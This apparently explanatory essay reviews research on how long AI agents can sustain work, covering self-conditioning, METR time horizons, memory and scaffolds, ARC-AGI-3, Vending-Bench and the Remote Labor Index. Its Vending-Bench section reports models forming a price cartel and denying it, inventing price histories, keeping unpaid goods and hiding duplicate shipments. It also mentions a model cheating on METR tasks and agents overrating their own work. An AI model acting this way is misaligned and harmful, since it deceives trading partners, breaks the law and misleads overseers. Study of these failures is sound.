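
Either the longer input or the model's own earlier mistakes might have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's previous answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With a flawless record, accuracy was still lower than at the start, though the largest models showed almost no drop. Adding mistakes to the record lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way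 will tend to continue a text full of errors with another error. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

By contrast, versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were equally accurate on turn 100 whether all the earlier answers in the record were right or all were wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

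Thinking also let models do more at once. In another experiment, the researchers supplied all the words together and found the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even very large models failed on lists of more than about six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors came at a constant rate, Gemini would make about one in 540 steps and GPT-5 one in 9,800. Both would score over 99.8% on a test of single steps.

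Simpler remedies helped little. Telling models to recheck the total at each turn helped some of them early on, but the checking filled their context window sooner, and other models made arithmetic mistakes in the checks themselves. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

This is good evidence for the argument from reasoning to agency, since training models to reason made them last longer at a task that requires no cleverness. But the argument should work best on this task, because every step is the same and the model can do it. Sinha and colleagues say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also reviewed records of failed runs on three more lifelike agent tests and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, which leaves most of them to other causes.

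### How METR measures the length of a task

Nobody can count the steps in a realistic software project. METR's time horizons use the time a skilled person needs instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Then it runs a model on each task, currently six times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

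chance of success = σ(β × (log H − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the previous section. When t equals H, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so H is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

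A model with a time horizon of two hours can do about half of the tasks in METR's collection that take a person two hours. The two hours is the person's working time, and the model is usually several times faster. These people are new to the task, as a freelance contractor would be, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker. A task must also be a single connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of a model could divide them up.

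In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. On these tasks, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 3 hours 34 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored about 12 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours". METR had originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, but on the new tasks they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the release, put current growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

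METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person at least that long. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview and from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The choice of tasks also matters, since GPT-5 had a horizon of only 2 hours 17 minutes on the earlier set. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the values of recent models by up to a fifth. In June it declined to give any robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert describes as a case of a model cheating.

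The same multiple of task length can also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, and its successors passed through that range first, so the recent doublings represent more progress than the early ones.

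*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest measurements, from 20 November 2026, on a revised set of tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

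### Slips or missing skills

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed that an AI agent might have a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of fatal failure in every minute of task length, counted in human time. This is pⁿ again with minutes in place of steps. Success would decay like a radioactive substance, halving each time the task grew by H:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/H)

A model's 50% horizon would then determine its horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times as long (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon would be about one seventieth as long.

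We can test the first of these ratios against METR's figures. By that ratio, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the figure that tdko relays from METR in a forum post is 25 minutes. The gap is larger for Claude Opus 4.5. METR first put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the fitted curve gave only 27 minutes, about one eleventh of the 50% horizon.

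So the real curve is much flatter than it would be under a constant hazard. Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest, but it should also succeed more often on very long ones. Extended to 52-hour tasks, the fitted curve still gives a 20% chance of success, while a constant hazard gives less than one in a thousand.

Self-conditioning can't explain the flatter curve, because it would make the curve steeper. If a model makes more errors as a task goes on, its success rate holds up on short tasks and then falls quickly on longer ones, which brings the two horizons closer together. Differences between tasks could easily flatten the curve.

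A constant error rate plus a minority of impossible tasks can produce Opus 4.5's 80% and 50% time horizons. Suppose the model attempts 100 tasks at each length, and 16 of each 100 require something it can't do, such as judging by eye whether a page layout looks right. On the other 84, it makes errors at a constant rate, so its chance of success halves with each additional 6 hours 26 minutes of task length. At 27 minutes, errors make it fail four of the 84, so it completes 80. At 4 hours 49 minutes, they make it fail 34, so it completes 50. This example is too simple, because it also has the model failing 16% of one-minute tasks, and current models complete nearly all of those. The share of impossible tasks must be small for short tasks and grow with task length.

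Repeated attempts at the same task provide more direct evidence. If GPT-5's failures near its horizon were accidents, each attempt would have roughly a 50% chance of success. In six attempts, it would always succeed on about one task in 64 and always fail on about another one in 64. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on about a third, far more than chance would produce. On complete freelance projects, success does not fall with length at all, which also suggests that failures come more from particular missing abilities than from accumulated slips.

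Some tasks that a model always fails may be broken, or may need a tool that its scaffold lacks. Others may contain a step that the model completes too rarely for a success to show up in six attempts. The 80% horizons are also less certain than they look. Those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both lie near the top of the range of task lengths over which Fithian found difficulty nearly constant. Where the curve is that flat, a small change in the results can greatly shift the point at which it crosses 80%, so the ratio of one eleventh may be far off. The pattern in the repeated attempts, however, doesn't depend on the fitted curve.

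If missing skills cause a large share of the failures, the argument from reasoning to agency is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. A model that halves its slip rate will more often finish tasks it already sometimes finishes, but it will still fail those that require a skill it lacks. It may acquire the missing skills in the same round of training, but that would be a separate effect, which pⁿ doesn't predict.

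### Where long runs break

METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones. Lengthening the same task makes it easier to see the effect of length alone. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a set of tests called HORIZON, which covers websites, the command line, databases and a simulated robot. They either inserted necessary steps or joined several tasks into one. They collected over 3,100 runs, mostly to see how GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet performed as the tasks grew longer.

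Success rates generally held steady or declined slowly at first, then fell sharply as tasks grew longer. Success on web tasks dropped sharply after a few added steps, while command-line and database tasks held up longer and robot tasks began to decline almost immediately. If the models had failed at a constant rate per step, each added step of the same kind would have removed the same proportion of the remaining successes, without a sudden drop. The models must have failed at a higher rate per step as the tasks grew.

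This and METR's unusually flat curve can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. A task that is made longer gets riskier as it goes on, much as in the running-total experiment. But in a varied collection of tasks, some long ones contain nothing difficult for the model and some short ones contain something it can't do, so failures are spread over a wide range of lengths.

Wang and colleagues also classified the failures. The most common causes included bad plans for part of the task, and instructions or facts the model had stopped taking into account. In one of their examples, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it finished copying the data. In another, an agent left deleted records in a table it made early on, and every later analysis used that table. Nothing crashed, so nothing prompted the agent to check its earlier work, and even correct later steps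 could produce wrong figures.

A language model did most of the classifying. On 40 failed runs, its labels agreed with one person's at 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts labelling 40 runs agreed less well, at 0.61, so the boundaries between the categories are somewhat fuzzy. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because they did not compare a range of model sizes. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models lasted much longer at plain execution. The models were also from 2025, and METR's horizons have grown several times over since then.

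### Whether a model can tell that it has gone wrong

Extra time should help an agent that can recognise its own mistakes. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) prompted agents to keep working whenever they tried to stop, until they had used up a set budget of text. Accuracy generally rose for a while and then levelled off or fell, and agents lost answers they had got right in shorter runs. Some of these losses were due to chance, because each longer run started from scratch. People may also spoil finished work when a boss keeps sending it back.

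The other half of the experiment is more worrying for the argument. Li and colleagues let agents make several independent attempts at the same task. With more attempts, the agents were more likely to get at least one right, but they often failed to pick it out. A mathematician using Lean doesn't have this problem, because the proof checker identifies the successful attempt.

An older experiment shows how much such a signal helps. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents and 61 human experts seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. Everyone began with a working solution and could score improvements to it. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

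The agents' 32 hours were spread over separate attempts rather than one continuous run, and only the best attempt counted, so the result reflects the value of extra attempts at least as much as stamina. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and occasionally one was excellent. They could use the score to choose which solution to keep, so the failures did almost no harm. These agents were built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the hours at which people overtook them in 2024 are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

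Few workplaces are as forgiving of mistakes as METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Very few of them punish a single mistake, for instance, and none requires dealing with other autonomous agents. When a mistake can't be undone, noticing it does little good, so a horizon measured on METR's tasks will overstate the length of work a model can handle. There are signs of such a gap in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon on research tasks inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

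### How far better reasoning carries

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that reasoning ability alone doesn't determine how often a model slips, and so how long it lasts on a task. In Li and colleagues' tests, it scored 61% on a set of mathematical reasoning problems when it had only the tools meant for them, close to GPT-5's 64%. When given tools for every kind of task at once, it fell to 24%, while GPT-5 stayed at 64%. It could add up only 120 numbers, while GPT-5 managed 2,176. METR gave it a 50% horizon of 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for OpenAI's o3 and about 80 for Claude Opus 4. tdko remarked that this was surprisingly poor for a model that was otherwise so good.

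One model from 2025 can't establish a rule, and the 61% may overstate how well it reasons. But its results fit the arithmetic. The difference between one slip in 540 steps and one in 9,800 matters little on problems that take a few dozen steps, but it largely determines whether a model succeeds at a task that takes thousands. A model could therefore reason very well on short problems and still break down early in long ones. A model that can finish very long proofs is less likely to fail this way, because it must already slip rarely or have a good way of catching its slips.

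How much of that carries over depends on the work. Long programming projects involve the kinds of steps that models do well, and tests expose many of the mistakes. Better reasoning should therefore let models finish longer projects, and METR's results suggest it has. Managing a client's account for a month may involve steps the model has never learned to do and mistakes that nobody points out. A model could therefore become ten times as accurate at everything it already does and still lose the client.

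## Memory, learning on the job and keeping to a goal

An account manager who nearly loses a client in March will remember why in April, but an AI model won't unless an outside system records what happened and puts that record into the model's input. Some observers think this lack of memory, more than slips or missing skills, makes a brilliant model a poor employee.

### What a model keeps

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold its general knowledge. Developers normally fix them before release, so they stay the same no matter how often a customer corrects the model. Cost is part of the reason. A company that serves everyone from identical copies can send each request to any idle machine, which would be much harder if each customer had private weights.

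Everything else the model knows about a job has to be in its context, the text it receives each time the scaffold calls it. Claude Opus 4.8 can take in up to a million tokens (short words or pieces of words), enough for several novels, but an agent that works for days uses far more.

A long job therefore involves many hand-overs, and information can be lost at each one. A reasoning model thinks privately before it acts, and some scaffolds delete that thinking after every action, so the model can see what it did but not why. When the context fills up, the scaffold either drops the oldest text or replaces it with a summary, which engineers call compaction. When the session ends, only saved files and notes remain, and the model has to open the right ones in the next session. If one copy of a model passes work to another, the second receives only the first's report.

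An agent can often easily look up a fact it has lost, but losing a reason does more damage because nothing shows that it is missing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation that he and the agent had worked hard to reach, because the explanation for it wasn't in the summary.

### Patel's saxophone

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes spending perhaps a hundred hours on AI tools for his podcast, meant to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about his taste and audience. He argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and only secondarily because they are intelligent.

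To show what is missing, Patel imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel says no set of instructions would be good enough, but this is the only way customers can teach a model. He grants that models learn within a session. After he rewrote a bad paragraph, the model's suggestions for the next one improved, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had picked up about his style.

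Patel wants continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job. Without it, he thought, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear even if companies made full use of the models of 2025. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December 2025, developers were paying to train models on particular programs such as web browsers and Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reproduces his argument that month that either models would soon learn such things by themselves, which would make the training pointless, or they wouldn't, which would mean human-level AI was not close.

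The dilemma exaggerates the conflict between training beforehand and learning on the job. Accountants do both, and neither makes the other pointless. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, disputes the economic claim instead. He thinks models could transform the economy without continual learning, because people would build around what the models can do rather than wait for them to fit jobs designed for humans. Firms already do something similar for their staff by keeping manuals and case notes, because employees forget things and leave.

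A long context can hold the whole manual, and written notes can carry a customer's corrections from one session to the next. Developers also release new models every few months, so they can eventually train in lessons that many customers share. That should work well for Excel, but it is less likely to work for one client's dislike of phone calls, which no developer will train on and the account manager may never have put into words.

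### A zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures this weakness as one part of a ten-part test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten parts, worth ten points each, are broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results.

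| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

A temp in his first week would pass most of the tests of memory storage, which include recalling the name of someone he met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that colleagues discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero for storage, although it got full marks in mathematics.

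*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total hides this, because an average lets strong abilities make up for absent ones. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would still have a form of amnesia.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual remedies "capability contortions". A long context substitutes for long-term memory, and a search tool for reliable recall. They think long contexts take too much computation, overload the model's attention and don't work for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. Reynolds (2025) says more bluntly in *From Checklists to Clusters* that such methods "fake persistence". Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real memory might be a small set of extra weights that keeps changing as the system gains experience.

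The score of zero makes most sense if it applies to the model without its aids. By then, ChatGPT could already draw on a user's earlier conversations. Users who tested the feature found that it recalled a detail from an old conversation either fully or not at all, which suggests that the software was looking up text rather than changing the model's weights. The difference wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted the name of yesterday's visitor.

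Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so their results don't show how far later models have come. Since then, context windows have grown, scaffolds have become better at saving a model's reasoning, and models have become much better at writing notes for themselves. None of this changes the weights, so a strict examiner could still give a 2026 model zero.

### Learning within a single job

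Patel's models improved over a few paragraphs. *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, looks at how much agents improve when they work on a task for at least 12 hours. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal proof and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. The researchers analysed about 38,000 hours of agents' work in all. An agent could test its work without limit in its own workspace. It could also submit the work to a hidden judge, which returned a score or comments.

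On any one task, progress was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed a smooth curve that the researchers call log-sigmoid:

S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢ_d / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β measures how steeply the score rises. If β is 1 and t_mid is one hour, the agent reaches 50% of its ceiling after one hour, 75% after three and 90% after nine.

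The researchers explain the curve by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. If x is the share already reached, progress depends both on x, which gives the agent something to build on, and on 1 − x, which is what remains to be done:

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

A rumour spreads through a town in the same way, slowly at first, fastest when about half the people know it, and slowly again at the end. The researchers use the logarithm of time because they assume each further level of difficulty multiplies the searching required.

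The curve's extremely close fit (an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect) is weak evidence for the theory of networks. A best-so-far score can never fall, averaging over 134 tasks would smooth almost any data, and other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points against 0.39 for this one. The curve is still useful for forecasting. When the researchers fitted it to the first six and a half hours, it predicted the rest of the 12-hour runs with a typical error of less than a point.

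To compare generations of models, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which all the models made similarly poor first attempts, and measured how much each model improved in two hours, which they call learning speed. It grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the trend among the leading models is that it doubles about every three months. A larger share of later models' submissions improved on their previous best, so the gains did not come only from submitting more often.

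A programmer who finishes more of a program in two hours may simply work well, without having learned anything from the work. To test whether experience mattered, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts of which only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1, so experience helped, but six fresh starts achieved most of that score. Part of the continuous run's advantage also came from saved work rather than lessons, since each restart wiped the agent's files.

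Keeping more of the experience in context also helped. After two hours, Opus 4.8 with a million tokens of context was 5.8 points ahead of the same model with 200,000, and after twelve hours it was still 4.4 points ahead. Both versions could save files, so saving files did not fully replace having the text in context.

All of this is learning within one job. The model's weights stay the same, so an agent that has spent 12 hours on a task starts the next one without what it learned unless someone gives it the files. Patel had already granted that models learn within a session, and *EdgeBench* adds that a session can now last for days and still bring improvement. The agents also had a judge to score their work, and they could submit more drafts than most clients would look at. In one run, an agent reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal made 224 submissions. Only 27 raised its best score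 by at least a tenth of a point, but together they helped take it from 42.8 to 67.0.

### One set of games, two scaffolds

The ARC-AGI-3 test shows most clearly how much a model's performance depends on what its scaffold lets it remember. The test consists of small grid games without instructions, so a player has to find out by trial what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve every game. In early results, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the test, read 160 replays and found that models often identified what a single action did but misinterpreted the game as a whole.

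OpenAI examined the scaffold after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

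ARC Prize now tests models in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own system for keeping reasoning and summarising long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter, where the run was also cheaper.

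On these games, memory helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. With its reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts that 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. The adapter had no private reasoning to save in this case, so the benefit presumably came from how it handled the record of the game. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). This may be because a model with no private reasoning does its working in the visible notes, which that harness keeps.

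TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many news stories did, because the two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That gain is still very large, and a better memory system can't explain it because both models used the same one. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote unusually precise and compact notes, using a shorthand it had invented to record objects, rules and unfinished plans. Its weights stored nothing about the games, but it had become much better at choosing what to write down for later use.

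### Whose memory is it?

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. OpenAI argues that its models learned in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a test that deletes it measures the scaffold as much as the model. Both positions are reasonable, and they differ partly over what counts as part of the model.

An accountant's ledgers are outside her head, but most people would count her use of them as part of her ability. She decides what to write in them, and she could do the same at another firm. By that standard, a model's ability includes its use of notes and summaries it writes for itself, especially if the same method works across many tasks. Instructions that a person wrote for one particular game are not part of the model's ability.

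Some cases lie in between. In another scaffold, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it built its own software for each game. For one maze it wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and finally wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, since the human testers had no scratch pad. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 in the vendor's own scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The claim also advertises the vendor's product, and the vendor may have used the public games, on which Sol also did better than on the hidden ones.

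An employer is buying the combination, so he doesn't need to settle which part deserves the credit. If memory of this kind is what a strong reasoner lacks, customers may be able to add much of it themselves, though it will suit some work better than other work. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules, and Astra could describe the state of one in a few lines, but a client relationship is much harder to summarize.

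### A year of selling drinks

An agent can remember every detail of a job and still lose track of its purpose. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests this by having a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refunds. Some suppliers cheat and others go out of business. The score is the model's bank balance at the end. According to an online summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the scaffold trims the context at 69,000 tokens and provides tools for notes and reminders. By summer, the model will therefore have lost the details of the spring unless it wrote them down.

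Drift was easy to see in an earlier trial with real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* let Claude run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices, with a second agent as chief executive. Claude started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

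In the simulation, the best models now make money steadily. Astra ends the year with $15,515 on average. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5, which ended with $11,182, but the difference is smaller than the $2,094 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's result.

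These models keep to the goal of making a profit, if anything too single-mindedly. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel with rival machines, steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, and denied having done so several simulated months later. In the September runs, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use on suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments, so written notes can evidently preserve a bad habit as reliably as a good one. The models kept the part of the goal that the score measures but dropped some of what a real owner would take for granted, such as obeying the law.

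Even the best balance is only about a quarter of what Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could earn, which Epoch AI gives as roughly $63,000 a year. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than measuring human performance. When it introduced the test, it attributed the shortfall to weak analysis as well as imperfect coherence. Real customers are harder to win than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start actual businesses, and several of these have made between zero and four sales each and lost money. One that prints funeral programmes has lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these results are still weak evidence about memory or drift.

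### Whether training gives only a fixed length

The writer Thane Ruthenis was more pessimistic in a "bear case" on AI progress in early 2025. He expected training on long tasks to produce agents that can handle tasks up to some fixed length but lose track of longer ones. Each reasoning model seemed to have a limit of this kind, and OpenAI had to scale up from o1 to o3 to extend it, although he had once thought that such models would learn a compact method of reasoning they could apply indefinitely. He predicted the same for agents, with each extension requiring steeply more computing power. People seem to be different, since an adult who can manage a two-week project can usually manage a two-year one, however badly, without special training.

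Ruthenis also doubted that models would make much progress on long tasks over the next few years. That prediction has held up poorly, as METR's time horizons have grown several times over since then, even allowing for their wide margins of error. The deeper claim is harder to test, because a limit that moves with every round of training would produce the same rising chart. Determining whether such a limit exists would require knowing what resources each extension took, which developers don't publish.

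The other results fit poorly with a limit on task length itself. Astra's weights were the same in both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, so at least part of the model's apparent limit came from the scaffold. *EdgeBench* ran two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks, and the average score followed the same smooth curve without a sudden collapse. In Vending-Bench, models pursue one goal through thousands of messages, many times more than their context can hold. The *EdgeBench* curve does flatten, though. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between its second and fourth hours but only 0.4 between its tenth and twelfth, and we can't tell from the data whether the agent ran out of ideas or there were few easy gains left.

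A reader who replied to Ruthenis proposed a different dividing line. Suppose an employer fires Alice halfway through a long job and replaces her with Bob, a capable stranger. On some jobs, Bob could read her notes, talk to her briefly and carry on. The reader expected models to manage such jobs at almost any length. He expected them to struggle with jobs that depend on many connected details that aren't on the internet, such as who promised what to whom and why the software has its odd structure. People start slowly on these jobs but keep getting better for months.

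This distinction fits the evidence better than a fixed length does. A vending business is easy to hand over, since a list of suppliers, prices and stock would give Bob most of what he needs, and a grid game is easier still. On jobs like these, agents with good notes already keep going for a very long time. Ruthenis might answer that few real jobs are this easy to hand over, and that an agent has to know which details matter before it can write Bob a useful note. Patel's video editor would be a much harder test, because after six months the editor knows things about the show that neither of them has written down.

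## How models do on whole pieces of professional work

A freelancer often works from a written brief and a folder of files for a client she has never met. Such work is among the easiest professional work to hand to a capable stranger, so models should do better at it than at a job like that of Patel's video editor. They have improved quickly, but in mid-2026 the best of them still failed about five projects out of six.

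### Commissioned projects and human judges

That figure comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects that people had already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers from the platform Upwork, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and added a few dozen projects from other sources. The set covers 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the largest took over 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

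An agent receives the brief, the client's files and a list of file formats the graders can open. A trained grader then compares its work with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish, so graders now judge the work as a whole. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

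Graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it would be if fewer projects had failed. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would still agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly all of them.

In the first results, released in October 2025, an agent called Manus came first with 2.5% (six projects) and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8% (two), according to Jones (2025), *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety had measured 6.3% (15 projects) for GPT-5.5, 8.3% (20) for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38) for Claude Fable 5. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck, but Fable 5's lead is probably real. Early press reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, but graders had covered only 218 of its projects before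 the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Mowshowitz has since noted a large further gain for Fable 5.2.

Some of the improvement came from a better scaffold. For the 2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety put each model in its developer's own coding agent and gave it a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, operated through screenshots and clicks. Each project could run for up to 24 hours and spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, sending it back until it was accepted or the budget ran out. The Center found this critic especially useful because the working agents overrated their own work.

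The index also tests a wider range of skills than any one employee has. The freelancers averaged 2,341 hours of work on Upwork, and each had a specialty. A good bookkeeper would fail at redesigning an engagement ring or animating an advertisement. If the 23 categories were equal in size, a model that did perfect work in one and failed at the rest would score about 4%, yet clients could use it in place of every freelancer in that category. A low automation rate therefore shows that a model can't take over just any remote job, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model could hold a particular one.

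### Why long projects are no harder than short ones

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took people and found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. If models failed mainly because small mistakes added up, their success rates would have fallen.

The absence of any clear decline is informative because accumulated slips should make success much less likely on longer projects. If a model's chance of success halved with every ten hours of human work, it would complete 87% of two-hour projects but only 6% of forty-hour ones. A decline that steep would be visible here, though a gentle one might not be, because Opus 4.8 had only 20 successes across all lengths.

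Whether a model can do a job apparently depends far more on the kind of work than on the amount. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music or playtest a video game, which a professional can do fairly quickly. But they need only minutes for some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

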